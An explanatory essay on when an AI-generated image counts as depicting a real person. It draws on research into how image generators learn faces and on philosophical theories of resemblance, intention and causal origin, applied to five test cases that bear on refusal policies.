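# When a generated image depicts a real person, and what follows for refusals

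## The question and five test cases

An image generator is an AI model that produces a picture from a written prompt, an input image or both. Some of these pictures show people who look like somebody who exists. Lawmakers and developers have begun to forbid certain pictures of real people. An EU ban on AI-generated sexual and intimate content without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Irish Legal News, in *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, says the ban targets applications that make intimate images of "identifiable people". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for the image generator inside ChatGPT, lists convincing deepfakes "of real people, places or events" among the images that violate the company's policies.

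A rule like that also requires a rule for deciding when an image is *of* somebody. OpenAI's system card does not define when an image depicts a real person, and usually a definition isn't needed. If a user types the name of a head of government and gets that person's face, the image clearly depicts that person. But a generator can also produce a face that matches someone nobody asked for, or turn a photograph of one person into a picture with a different face. In these cases "a real person" could mean several things, and a system must use one of those meanings to decide whether to allow or refuse the image.

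The safeguards also use different evidence. OpenAI checks the request before generating an image, checks any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. The check on the prompt can find a name, but the generated face can be checked only in the finished image, where no name is attached to it.

### How a generator links a name to a face

Developers train an image generator on a very large set of captioned images, much of it scraped from the web. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, which researchers like to study because its training data is open, learned from 2.3 billion images with English captions. During training, the software adds random noise to an image, and the model practises removing it with the caption as a guide. Suppose several thousand captions contain one politician's name, and most of the photographs beside them show the same face. The model makes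 smaller errors if it restores that face whenever the name appears, and training strengthens whatever reduces errors. The resulting link between name and face is a tendency spread across the model's numerical settings, not an entry that someone wrote. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and a name in the prompt steers the result towards the face.

The name has to appear beside the face fairly often in the training data. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how often for three versions of Stable Diffusion. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they counted each person's pictures in the training data, generated 1,000 images per person and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real ones. They then looked for the number of training pictures at which the match suddenly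 improved. For two of the versions, this threshold was 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For the third, which had a larger training set and a different text component, it was 527 and 369. When 15 people rated a sample of the images by eye, their judgements agreed with the celebrity threshold 82.5% of the time.

These figures are rough. A direct test would retrain the same model many times with different numbers of pictures of one person, which would cost millions of dollars. Verma and colleagues instead compared different people within finished models, assuming that all faces are about equally easy to learn. The models are also old now, and the researchers do not claim that the numbers apply to other models. These models mostly had no usable link between a person's name and face when trained on fewer than a few hundred pictures of that person, and this general pattern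 is more believable than any particular threshold.

Captions are also unreliable, since on average only 60% of the images whose caption mentioned a person showed that person. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 training images, well above the threshold, yet the model imitated her face poorly, perhaps because she was alone in just six of them. The model seemed to need only 172 images to imitate Thandiwe Newton well, because the researchers' first search missed another 12,177 under the older spelling "Thandie".

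When a generator has no face for a name, it makes one up. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, from world-famous to obscure, and paired each with a near-miss, such as "Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster". They asked four models for four pictures under every name. A familiar name tended to produce the same face each time. With an unfamiliar name the faces varied more, and the models produced a plausible stranger whose apparent sex or ethnicity fit the name. From the pictures alone, the researchers could tell real names from invented ones 79% of the time for the model SDXL-Base, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, the method did about as well as guessing on all four models, so an obscure person's real name works much like an invented one.

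Whether a generated image shows a real person's face also depends on the model, so the prompt alone is not enough to tell. Alper and colleagues found that SDXL models reproduced the face of the actress Casey Wilson fairly well, while Flux models given the same name produced generic faces that did not match hers.

### When the face comes from a photograph

Everything so far concerns faces that the model learned in training. When a user uploads a photograph, the model receives it alongside the prompt and can carry the person's features into the result, even if that person never appeared in the training data. One photograph can be enough to reproduce a face, whereas learning one in training took several hundred. Editing therefore exposes private people to a risk that prompting by name mostly does not.

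The ordinary uses are harmless. Google recommends its Nano Banana 2 model to people who want to see themselves with different hairstyles, in a help page titled *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. Schmid (2026) explains in *Developer Guide* that the same model can keep its subjects consistent across as many as 14 reference images. The instruction determines what the model keeps. A user may want the face in a new setting, or may want only the pose or the clothes.

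The user does not have to upload the photograph, either. Android Authority reports that users who connect their Google Photos library can have Gemini use real pictures of themselves and their families, with the library's existing labels as context. A private name or a word like "sister" can then lead Gemini to a face that the model never learned. Some generators also search the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a reasoning mode that can use live web search data when making an image. Nano Banana 2 can fetch pictures from the web as visual context, though The Decoder notes that this image search does not work for people.

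### A picture of a man and a picture of this man

"It's a picture of a man" can describe the kind of thing a picture shows, or it can begin to answer the question of which man it shows. The philosopher Nelson Goodman complained in 1968 that "represents" has the same ambiguity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) explains. "Goya's portrait represents the Duke of Wellington" relates a picture to a person. "Rubens' painting represents Pegasus" has the same grammar, but Pegasus doesn't exist, so on Goodman's account the sentence only classifies the painting by type.

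Philosophers now often split a picture's content along this line. Its *singular content* is the particular individual it is of, and its *attributive content* is the set of properties it shows, such as being a tall woman in a red coat. Two portraits of Tolstoy have the same singular content but almost completely different attributive content. Kramskoy's, from 1873, shows a dark-haired man sitting in a black smock, and Repin's, from 1901, shows a grey-haired man standing in a white one. Much of the dispute over generated images is about whether the reverse is also possible, so that two pictures could match dot for dot and yet be of different people, such as identical twins.

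Many pictures have no singular content. Genre paintings, for example, show a peasant or a card player without showing any particular one. Other pictures fall into a middle category. The philosopher Enrico Terrone gives the example of Renoir's painting of a crowded Paris dance, in which viewers see individual dancers but can understand the painting without knowing who they were. In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone concludes that many pictures don't need a rule about identity.

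A prompt such as "an old fisherman" specifies only properties, yet the generated image may be as detailed as a passport photograph. A face that specific can lead viewers to ask whose it is, but the detail alone does not show that the image depicts anyone in particular.

### The standard of correctness

When someone sees a particular person in a picture, we can still ask whether they are right. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave this question its usual form. He thought that looking at a picture involves *seeing-in*, which means being aware of a marked surface and at the same time seeing something in it, such as a bison or a king. But people can also see things in a surface that it doesn't depict. *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness* (Newall 2011) gives two examples. Newall can see a friend's face in a portrait by the Florentine painter Pontormo, even though the portrait isn't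 of his friend. A chance stain on a wall may also look like something without being a picture of it.

Wollheim used the term *standard of correctness* for whatever makes it right to see one thing in a picture and wrong to see another. His example was Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII. Wollheim said that after watching too many old films, he might look at the portrait and see the actor Charles Laughton. He would really see Laughton in it, but he would be mistaken about the picture.

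The standard covers kinds of thing as well as individuals. For example, some art historians saw a sleeping dog at a saint's feet in a sixteenth-century engraving, but Wollheim held that the animal was a lamb. Terrone therefore separates a kind-standard from an individual-standard. Nobody doubts that a generated portrait shows a human being, so the individual-standard is the one that matters here.

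Terrone also draws a more useful distinction, between what the standard does and what fixes it. Philosophers who agree that there must be a standard disagree about its source. Wollheim thought it was the artist's intention, others look to the causal history of the image, and a third answer is that recognisable resemblance is enough by itself. These answers can conflict for a generated image. They rarely do for an ordinary portrait photograph, because the sitter is the person the photographer meant to show, the person in front of the lens and the person whom friends recognise in the print.

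### The five cases

A generated image can be related to a real person in three ways. *Resemblance* holds when the image is recognisable, meaning that viewers who know the person's appearance would take it to show that person. *Intention* holds when the user who wrote the prompt meant the image to show that person, though it is disputed whether the user is the image's maker. *Causal origin* holds when a causal chain leads from the person's appearance, through photographs or training data, to the image.

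1. **The named politician.** A prompt names a famous politician, and the face that comes out is recognisably that politician's. The model learned it from captioned photographs.

2. **The unknown name.** A prompt names a private person, perhaps the user's neighbour. The model has no face for the name, so it invents one, and the result looks like nobody in particular. The training data contain no pictures of the neighbour.

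3. **The double in the café.** A user asks for "a woman in a café" and has no one in mind. By coincidence the woman in the picture is the exact double of a living stranger whose photograph was never in the training data. Her friends would swear it was her.

4. **The unnamed singer.** A user asks for "a famous pop star", again with no one in mind, and gets a face that any fan would recognise as one particular singer's. OpenAI's older generator DALL·E 3 could do this.

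5. **The borrowed pose.** A user uploads a stranger's photograph because the pose is useful. In the finished image the figure stands just as the stranger stood, with a different face that nobody would connect with the stranger.

| Case | Resemblance | Intention | Causal origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The named politician | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The unknown name | no | yes | no |
| 3. The double in the café | yes | no | no |
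| 4. The unnamed singer | yes | no | yes |
| 5. The borrowed pose | no | no | yes |

Case 3 is close to Newall's example of seeing a friend in a Pontormo portrait. A Florentine nobleman sat for that portrait, so anyone who says "that's my friend" can be told who it really is. But nobody sat for the image of the woman in the café. Photographs of many other women helped shape her face, and none of those women is an obvious candidate for the person depicted.

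Cases 3 and 4 can look identical to an outsider. In both, a user typed a general description and got a recognisable face, and an outsider would need the training data to tell whether the match was luck. If the model is closed, the user and the person in the picture may have no way to find out.

The "yes" for case 5 is the weakest in the table. If the stranger had held an arm differently, the generated figure would too, so the picture does depend causally on that person's body. But it keeps only the stranger's posture, not their face. Anyone who thinks origin decides what an image depicts has to say how much of a person the image must preserve.

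## The view that recognisable resemblance decides

The simplest view is that a generated image depicts the person it looks like. On this view, an image is of someone if viewers who know what that person looks like would take it to show that person, regardless of what the user had in mind or what was in the training data.

The best argument for the view is that people react to the person they recognise in an image, however it was made. Suppose a picture circulates of a recognisable teacher lying drunk on a pavement. Parents and colleagues react the same way whether the user typed the teacher's name, typed "a drunk man" and got the face by accident, or edited a photograph, because they can't see any of that in the picture. Viewers often can't even tell that an image was generated, as Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) report for faces people already know in *AI-generated images of familiar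 faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. An outsider can also check resemblance by looking, whereas the user's intention and the model's training are usually hidden.

This argument shows that an image can affect someone by looking like them, but not that it depicts them. Briscoe (2016), in *Depiction, Pictorial Experience, and Vision Science*, points out that a decoy duck lures other ducks because it looks like one, and a counterfeit banknote works because it looks like money. Each stands in for its original without representing it. For Briscoe, an object that looks like something represents it only if its function is to guide viewers' beliefs about that thing or their actions towards it. An accidental likeness of the teacher could do as much harm as a portrait without having that function. Defenders of the resemblance view therefore have to explain why looking like someone amounts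 to being a picture of them, and philosophers have tried to define the resemblance in several ways.

### Likeness, experienced likeness and recognition

Plain resemblance theories look for a likeness between the picture and the thing itself. The difficulty is that a flat patch of colour doesn't have the shape of a head. The philosopher John Hyman addresses this with the idea of *occlusion shape*. Straight lines from a viewer's eye to the edges of an object form a cone, and the outline of a flat slice through that cone is the object's occlusion shape from that position. A round coin seen at an angle has an elliptical occlusion shape. Hyman holds that a region of a picture has exactly the same shape as the occlusion shape of whatever it shows, and that this is a matter of optics, not psychology. Catharine Abell, another resemblance theorist, lets the respects in which a picture must resemble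 its object vary from picture to picture. She requires the picture to capture the object's "overall appearance", so that viewers can tell the object from things they would not ordinarily mistake for it.

Robert Hopkins thinks that seeing something in a picture involves experiencing the marks as resembling the object in *outline shape*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this general type of experience with the example of meeting an old friend's grown-up child and being struck by the likeness. The experience is real even if nobody can say how the two faces are alike, or whether they truly are. Outline shape appears to be the same property as Hyman's occlusion shape, but Hopkins requires only that the viewer experience the match.

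That change helps with pictures of things that don't exist, because a portrait can't resemble Santa Claus but people can experience it as resembling him. In *Intentionality and Inexistence* (2014), the philosopher Ben Blumson objects that everyone who looks at Santa's portrait would then be having a mistaken experience, even in perfect light and knowing that there is no Santa.

Recognition theories explain depiction without appealing to an experience of likeness. Flint Schier noticed that people who can read one picture in a given style can read new ones without further lessons, provided they can recognise the things shown. Someone who can make out a drawing of a cat, and knows what dogs look like, can also make out a drawing of a dog, whereas learning the French word for "cat" doesn't teach anyone what "chien" means. Schier concluded that a picture of something is a representation that triggers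 the viewer's ability to recognise that thing.

Dominic Lopes developed the idea further by separating two levels of recognition, as *Depicting Depictions*, a philosophical paper on pictures within pictures, explains. A viewer recognises the features that the marks make up, such as a narrow face under a fringe, and may then recognise whose features they are. Everyone who looks at the double in the café recognises the features, but only her friends recognise whose they are. The dispute over generated images is almost entirely about that second step.

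The versions of this view give different results for caricature. A cartoon that doubles the size of a singer's chin matches the singer's face poorly in shape, yet fans recognise it at once. This fits a theory based on recognition better than one that measures shapes. With photorealistic faces, which image generators usually produce, all the versions tend to pick out the same person.

### The condition these philosophers add

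None of these philosophers thinks that resemblance alone settles which individual a picture is of. Hyman, who says so most directly, argues that resemblance explains how a picture presents its subject (Tolstoy as seated and dark-haired, for instance) but not why the subject is Tolstoy. In the normal case, he explains that by the artist's intention. Abell counts a resemblance only if the maker intended it and meant viewers to notice the intention.

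Theories built on the viewer's response need an extra condition for a different reason, which is that viewers can see things in a surface that it does not depict, as with the stain on the wall. *Depicting Depictions* reports that defenders of experienced resemblance and of recognition therefore both add a standard of correctness. Hopkins uses a mixed standard, based on intention for handmade pictures and causation for photographs.

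Lopes includes the extra condition in his definition of a picture. In his theory, pictures carry information from their subjects to their viewers. Roy Harris, in an unfriendly review for *Times Higher Education*, quotes Lopes's definition of a picture as a representation carrying "information on the basis of which its source can be identified". The woman in the café is not the source of anything in the image that looks like her, so by this definition her friends' recognition isn't enough to make it a picture of her.

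Schier himself described a case that counts against relying on the viewer's response alone. He imagined a blank canvas that mysteriously gives people the illusion of seeing a portrait of Marilyn Monroe. Everybody "recognises" her, but the canvas presumably depicts nothing.

The pure view, on which recognisable resemblance is enough for an image to depict a real person, has less support from theorists of depiction than the label "resemblance theory" suggests. Its defenders have to rely mainly on the argument about how images affect people, and they have to answer two old objections without appealing to intention or causation.

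### Goodman's objections

Nelson Goodman rejected the claim that one thing depicts another if and only if it appreciably resembles it. Nobody had proposed anything so crude, but his objections are still the standard ones. Everything resembles itself to the highest possible degree, but pictures don't normally depict themselves. Resemblance also runs both ways. If Goya's portrait looks like the Duke of Wellington, then the Duke looks just as much like the portrait, but he is not a picture of it. Goodman added that a painting often looks more like a copy of itself than like the person it shows, yet it doesn't depict the copy.

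The same point applies to software that compares faces, which typically turns each face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and measures the distance between two lists. The distance from a generated face to a singer's photograph is the same as the distance from the photograph to the generated face, and that distance doesn't make either one a picture of the other.

The usual reply is that resemblance is meant to explain why a representation is a picture rather than, say, a description, not why it represents at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the word "now", which refers to the time at which someone says it. Simultaneity is symmetric and reference isn't, but simultaneity can still explain what "now" refers to.

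This reply works for Hyman because he also appeals to intention. A defender of the pure view needs a different reply, and can easily avoid Goodman's examples by claiming only that an image that is already a picture of a human being depicts a particular person if and only if it recognisably resembles that person. This claim doesn't apply to the Duke, who is not a picture, and the portrait cannot depict itself or its copy, since neither is a person.

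He also worried about pictures that show a kind of thing and no particular instance. His concern was that a painting of a peasant can't resemble a peasant unless it resembles some particular peasant. Hyman answers that "resembles" has two uses. "Darwin resembles Socrates" relates two people, while "Socrates resembles a satyr" only describes how Socrates looks. Similarly, an image can look like a woman in a café without looking like any woman who exists. Most requests for "a woman in a café" presumably produce images of this kind.

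Even after the repair, the pure resemblance view implies that a picture of one person is also a picture of anyone else it recognisably resembles. A photograph of one identical twin would be a picture of both, even if the other twin was in another city when it was taken. Goodman's own theory has the same difficulty. He thought that what a picture stands for depends only on the arrangement of its colours and the rules of a symbol system. It seems to follow that a portrait portrays everybody who fits it, so few portraits are of a single person.

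### The ant and Churchill

In a 1981 example from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawls across a patch of sand and, by pure chance, leaves a line that looks like a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought the ant had not drawn Churchill, because resemblance is the only connection between the line and him. The ant has no idea who Churchill is, and no chain of causes runs from his face to the sand.

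In *Depiction and Intention*, a chapter of the same book, Blumson agrees and tries to explain why people are tempted to say otherwise. He varies the example so that the ant's track has the shape of the words "Churchill wins". The ant hasn't stated that Churchill wins, but the words have a standard meaning in English, and readers supply it. Churchill's caricature may likewise have a standard shape that people know from newspapers. If the ant had traced the face of a politician whom nobody ever caricatures, Blumson thinks the line would not depict that politician, however good the match.

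On this explanation, two of the test cases for generated images should differ. If the pull towards saying "that's her" comes from a shared stock of famous faces, it should be strong for the unnamed singer, whose face is widely known, as Churchill's is, and weak for the double in the café, whose face is not.

A defender of resemblance can still resist the comparison with Putnam's ant, because the example combines the question of whether a track in the sand is a picture at all with the question of whether it depicts a particular person. Much of the reluctance to say that the track shows Churchill may come from doubt that it is a picture. A generated image of a woman in a café looks like a picture, and people use it as one, so intuitions about the ant may be a poor guide to whether the image depicts a particular person. But this reply only weakens Putnam's example, and gives no positive reason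 to think that an image depicts someone it matches by accident.

### Recognisable to whom?

Goodman also objected that there is no single way an object looks, since one viewer sees a fiddler where another sees a friend or a fool. This matters in practice for faces, because some viewers may recognise the person in an image when others don't, so whether the image counts as recognisable depends on which viewers are used as the test.

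Letting the general public judge resemblance works for celebrities but not for the teacher, whom the public has never seen. Strangers could compare the image with a photograph of him, but Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, note that the average person gets 20 to 30% of such comparisons of unfamiliar faces wrong, and that passport officers have shown similar error rates. Philosophers have mostly excluded strangers anyway. Hopkins counts someone as a suitable viewer only if they know what the depicted object looks like, and Schier and Lopes require that they be disposed to recognise it. Psychologists who study likeness have reached a similar position. *Not the norm*, a paper on judgements of facial likeness, reports that the closest thing to a definition in the field is a comparison between an image and the viewer's stored memory of the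 person, which a stranger does not have.

This suggests that acquaintances should be the judges, and their reactions also affect a private person most. However, acquaintances remember a person differently, so on this definition whether an image is a likeness depends on who judges it. They can also mistake someone else for the person they know. *A descriptive study on misidentifications of a person as a familiar person* collected reports of such mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 3, the 77 participants who could answer every question rated the similarity of the two faces at 1.62 on average, against 2.49 for hairstyle, 2.38 for build and 2.25 for clothing. These mistakes happened in everyday encounters, and a friend studying a picture on a screen would probably do better. Still, an acquaintance's first impression may depend a good deal on hairstyle, so acquaintances need time to examine an image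 before they judge it.

The person shown may be a poor judge of whether an image resembles them, even though they have the most at stake. *Choosing face*, a study of how people pick profile photographs, cites earlier evidence that people have trouble seeing their own faces accurately and view them too favourably. Someone may sincerely disagree with all their friends about whether an image looks like them, either seeing a likeness their friends don't or missing one they do.

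People and machines that are equally good at recognising faces can still disagree about who looks like whom. Towler and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to forensic examiners, to "super-recognisers" (people with an exceptional natural talent for faces) and to ten face-recognition networks. On a measure of how well they separated pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people, the examiners scored 91.0%, the super-recognisers 88.0% and the networks 87.6%, with no statistically significant difference between them. Novices scored 76.2%. Despite their similar scores, the human experts and the networks disagreed about how similar the faces were. The super-recognisers also sometimes declared with great confidence that two different people were the same person, an error the forensic examiners never made with that much confidence.

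A machine standard would also change with the software. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* cites experiments between 2011 and 2014 in which commercial programs could not tell identical twins apart, whereas the newer network described in the paper outperforms people at the task. It would be odd if the same picture depicted both twins in 2014 but only one of them after a software upgrade.

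Of these candidates, acquaintances who look carefully fit the view best. They can recognise private people as well as famous ones, and the argument from how images affect people is largely about acquaintances. Courts face the same choice because they need a workable test of who counts as identifiable.

### How common are doubles?

If exact doubles never occurred, the double in the café would be only a thought experiment. Researchers have looked for unrelated people who look alike, and whether such doubles exist depends heavily on how alike they have to be.

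Joshi, Rigau and colleagues (2022), in *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities*, ran pictures of 32 pairs of lookalikes, found and photographed by François Brunelle, through three face-recognition programs. All three programs matched 16 of the pairs, so software can also match strangers who look alike to people. The pairs were in the sample because somebody had already noticed the likeness, so the study cannot show how often an ordinary person has a double.

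*Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (Sami, Soleymani and colleagues, 2022) measured how often face-comparison programs score unrelated people as being as alike as identical twins. The threshold was the average score that a program gave to a pair of identical twins. In roughly 28 million comparisons between different people in one collection, FaceNet, a research program, scored 97 at or above the threshold, or about one in 290,000. A commercial program scored 16,274 that high, or about one in 1,700. In a larger collection, 792 of some 240 million FaceNet comparisons reached the threshold. Twin-like strangers were rare with both programs, but the commercial program found more than 160 times as many matches as FaceNet in the same collection. The researchers say that their collections are too small to estimate how many people in the general population have such a double.

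Lookalikes can also usually be told apart. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, found that a state-of-the-art face recognition system confused two people far more often when they were lookalikes. They then trained a second program to distinguish lookalike pairs from pairs of images of the same person. When the program was set so that its two error rates were equal, it mistook about 2.7% of lookalike pairs for one person and about 2.7% of same-person pairs for lookalikes.

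In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) searched four collections of real photographs for the closest match to each face in nine collections of synthetic faces. They then counted how many of these pairs face recognition programs declared to be the same person, with each program set to wrongly match 0.1% of ordinary pairs of different people. Nearly every synthetic face matched somebody in the two real collections scraped from the web, even when the generator had not been trained on those photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call such matches *phantom leakage*, because they look like copying where no copying could have happened.

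The results varied widely with the program used to match faces. For one generator that had not been trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, three programs matched 0.2%, 55.9% and 98.9% of its faces to someone in the collection.

The likeliest explanation is that among hundreds of thousands of real faces, some stranger's will nearly always be close enough. Borsukiewicz and colleagues illustrate this with one of the real collections, where the closest *other* real person tended to be even more similar than the closest synthetic face. If a match at this level made an image a picture of someone, many ordinary photographs would be pictures of people who were never in front of the camera. A defender of the resemblance view has to demand a much closer likeness, nearer to that of twins. At that level, an accidental double is uncommon in any one comparison, but image generators make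 so many faces that some will surely occur.

### The view applied to three cases

This view easily settles the case of the unknown name. Nobody who knows the neighbour would recognise the invented face, so the image is not of the neighbour. Many people will find this right, but Blumson discusses a possible counterexample. Misinformed police draw a wanted poster showing a tall, bearded brunette, when the criminal is short, clean-shaven and blond. The poster looks nothing like him, but it still seems to be a picture of him, though a bad one. A defender can answer that the name and the crime printed on the poster pick the criminal out and the drawing doesn't. If the user posts the invented face with the neighbour's name underneath, the caption picks out the neighbour in the same way. That answer is reasonable, but it rules out truly unrecognisable portraits. For example, a child's unrecognisable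 drawing of her mother would not be of her mother unless somebody labelled it.

The view is most convincing in the case of the unnamed singer. Every fan recognises the face, and it would be strange to tell them they are wrong because the user never typed a name. On the resemblance view, they are right because the image looks recognisably like the singer, which they can see without knowing which photographs the model learned from.

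The singer's case can't establish the view, because the model learned her face from photographs of her. Someone who thinks causal origin decides will therefore reach the same verdict. To test whether recognisability decides, we need a case where the face is still recognisable as hers but the model didn't learn it from photographs of her, as with the double in the café.

If recognisable resemblance decides whom an image depicts, a generated image that happens to look like a stranger depicts her, even if the user has never heard of her and the model never processed a picture of her. If she has an identical twin, the image depicts the twin too. An image that depicts nobody today could also come to depict someone not yet born, once she grows up to look like it. Newall can see a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, and if the likeness is close enough, the view implies that the portrait depicts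 the friend, although it was painted some four centuries before the friend's time.

A defender could accept all this and say that being depicted is less special than people assume. Or they could restrict the view so that resemblance decides only when a picture has no sitter. That resolves the Pontormo case, but the defender must then admit that some other relation takes priority over resemblance whenever that relation is present. The restriction doesn't help with the café image, because it has no sitter.

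Finally, suppose that someone who dislikes the woman comes across the café image, notices the likeness and posts it under her name. Most people would readily say that it is now being passed off as a picture of her, and many would say that it has become one. Blumson allows something similar for found objects, where an artist can make a piece of driftwood depict a spade by displaying it so that people see a spade in it. On the pure resemblance view, the image depicted the woman all along, because the face has not changed, and the posting only drew attention to this. Anyone who thinks that the posting changed whom the image depicts needs a theory in which people's purposes help determine what an image depicts.

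## The view that the maker's intention decides

On this view, an image depicts whoever its maker meant it to show. The best reason to believe this comes from identical twins. Suppose a painter who has known the twins Anna and Beth since childhood paints a portrait of Anna from memory as a present for Anna's husband. The face fits Beth just as well, and the painter can't tell which twin any particular memory of that face comes from. Still, nobody would call it a portrait of Beth, and the only reason it isn't one is that the painter meant to paint Anna.

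The painter has to work from memory here because, if Anna had sat for the portrait, her presence would also explain why it is of her. Terrone imagines two portraits, one of each twin, that look exactly alike. In his terms they are the same *image* but different *pictures*, because anyone who takes Anna's portrait to be of Beth has misunderstood it. People who simply enjoy what they see in the surface can't be wrong about which twin it is, but those who try to understand the picture need to know something about its history.

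Image generators could easily produce such cases. Someone who wants a birthday card showing Beth, but has only a photograph of her sister Anna, might upload that instead. The face on the card comes from Anna and resembles both sisters, but most people would probably say that the card shows Beth. Similarly, painters have long hired models to pose as saints, and the finished altarpiece shows the saint rather than the model.

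### The intention has to succeed

Wollheim didn't think that intending to depict something is enough to depict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his story about a community whose members can already see things in surfaces. One of them marks a surface so that the others will see a bison in it. If they can, the community from then on counts seeing a bison as correct, and seeing something else, or nothing, as a mistake. The artist's intention sets the standard only "in so far as" the artist fulfils it, so marks that come out as an unreadable smear don't depict a bison.

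*Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) adds a further condition from Wollheim's theory. The painter must make it possible to see the intended thing and must also let viewers work out that they are supposed to see it, so a private intention is not enough.

The obvious objection is that a picture might depict something other than what its maker intended, just as a sentence can mean something other than what the speaker meant by it. Abell accepts that this can happen. In one of her examples, someone sets out to draw a svelte man, but the drawing looks more like a fat man, and she says that it could then depict a fat man.

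That example concerns how the man looks. If a portrait meant to flatter a politician comes out jowly, it is natural to say that it still shows him, and shows him as jowly. The maker's intention seems to do more to determine who is in a picture than how they look in it, which fits Hyman's view of the Tolstoy portraits.

### Pictures as communication

Abell and Blumson both build on the British philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) began with sentences such as "Those spots mean measles". A speaker can't consistently say this and add that the patient doesn't have measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called this natural meaning and contrasted it with what people mean by a word, a gesture or a siren.

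On Grice's definition of this second kind, a person means something by an action if they intend it to affect an audience, for instance by giving them a belief, and intend the audience to come to that belief by recognising the intention. *Defining Depiction*, another chapter of Blumson's book, repeats Grice's example of why the first intention isn't enough. A murderer leaves somebody else's bloodstained handkerchief at the scene, intending the police to believe that its owner did it. The murderer hasn't *told* the police anything, and the plan works only if they don't notice that anyone intended anything. Blumson gives a visual equivalent. The door to a secret tunnel looks exactly like part of a bookcase, and its owner wants visitors to believe it is, but the door is a disguise, not a picture.

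The audience also needs some evidence of the intention. In another of Grice's examples, a customer hands over the exact price of one brand of cigarettes and expects the shopkeeper to work out from the amount which brand to fetch. People rely on conventional meanings to interpret words and, Blumson says, on resemblance to interpret pictures. If someone sends a friend a generated image of a head of government dancing the tango, the friend recognises the face and gathers whom the joke is about.

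After several repairs, Blumson arrives in *Depiction and Intention* at roughly the following definition. A picture depicts someone if and only if its maker successfully intends that, should it reach an audience of the right kind:

1. the picture resembles that person in a certain respect;
2. the audience recognises that resemblance;
3. the audience infers, partly from the resemblance, that the maker intends the picture to affect them in some way, to do so by giving them a reason, and to have them recognise these intentions.

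The phrase "should it reach an audience" covers the case of a pirate who draws a treasure map for his heirs but plans to dig up the treasure himself and destroy the map. The map depicts the island even if he never expects anyone to use it. The word "successfully" rules out the scribbles of a madman who sincerely believes that everyone will see a Tibetan mountain landscape in them. The maker must intend to give the audience a reason because otherwise a canvas painted to set off an epileptic fit could meet the definition.

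This is a lot to attribute to someone who typed a name and pressed return. Blumson answers that the intentions are mostly tacit, like those of a person driving a car.

Abell, in *Pictorial Implicature*, is more concerned with how viewers find out what a maker meant, since they have usually never met the maker. Her example is the sign on a women's toilet door, which shows a woman in a triangular dress with her head floating free of her shoulders. Viewers assume that the designer was trying to communicate something true, relevant and sufficiently informative. No woman looks like that, so they conclude that the designer meant an ordinary woman. Abell argues that a maker's intention determines what a picture depicts only if viewers could work it out in this way from the picture's appearance and general knowledge, without special information about that picture or how someone came to make it.

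This limit causes a problem in the twins example, because general knowledge can't tell viewers which of two identical women a portrait shows. They learn that from a title or by asking the husband. If the limit applied to which individual a picture depicts, the portrait wouldn't depict Anna in particular, and the intention view would lose its best example. It makes more sense to apply Abell's limit only to the qualities a picture shows its subject as having, and to let titles and captions help settle who the subject is.

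### Pierini on deepfakes

Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, applies the intention view to pictures and videos that deep-learning software generates or modifies. Pierini argues that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to. Photographs and ordinary videos, by contrast, are correctly interpreted as showing the scene the camera recorded, whatever the photographer wanted to show.

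The argument rests on the maker's control over the image. According to Pierini, someone who makes a deepfake controls what it shows about as much as someone who draws or paints does, whereas a camera records what is in front of it. Pierini refers to a well-known video in which Barack Obama appears to speak words that the actor Jordan Peele performed. The video shows Obama rather than Peele because its creators wanted it to show Obama.

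Pierini extends these claims to images made with DALL·E, where the comparison with painting is less secure. Someone who types the name of a famous politician controls who appears, in the sense that a different famous name would have produced a different face. They lose that control with an obscure name, because the model generates an invented face. A spelling mistake can have the same effect, whereas a portrait painter who misspells the sitter's name still paints the sitter. *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022), a blog post, reports that the image generator Midjourney reliably produced pictures resembling Marx when given his name. For "karl marks" it produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird perched on a doorknob and a scruffy man in glasses.

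Users who ask only for "a woman in a café" control very little about her face. Pierini's argument is therefore much more convincing for face swaps and edited photographs than for pictures that start from a short general prompt.

Pierini also has a plausible explanation of why people misread these images. Viewers can no longer be sure whether to interpret a photorealistic image by what a camera recorded or by what somebody wanted to show. Someone who takes a generated picture of a senator in handcuffs for a photograph can still identify the senator correctly and be wrong only in thinking that there was an arrest. The habit of reading such images as photographs may also partly explain why it is tempting to say that the double in the café is really her. If the image were a photograph, her friends' recognition would be good evidence that she had been there.

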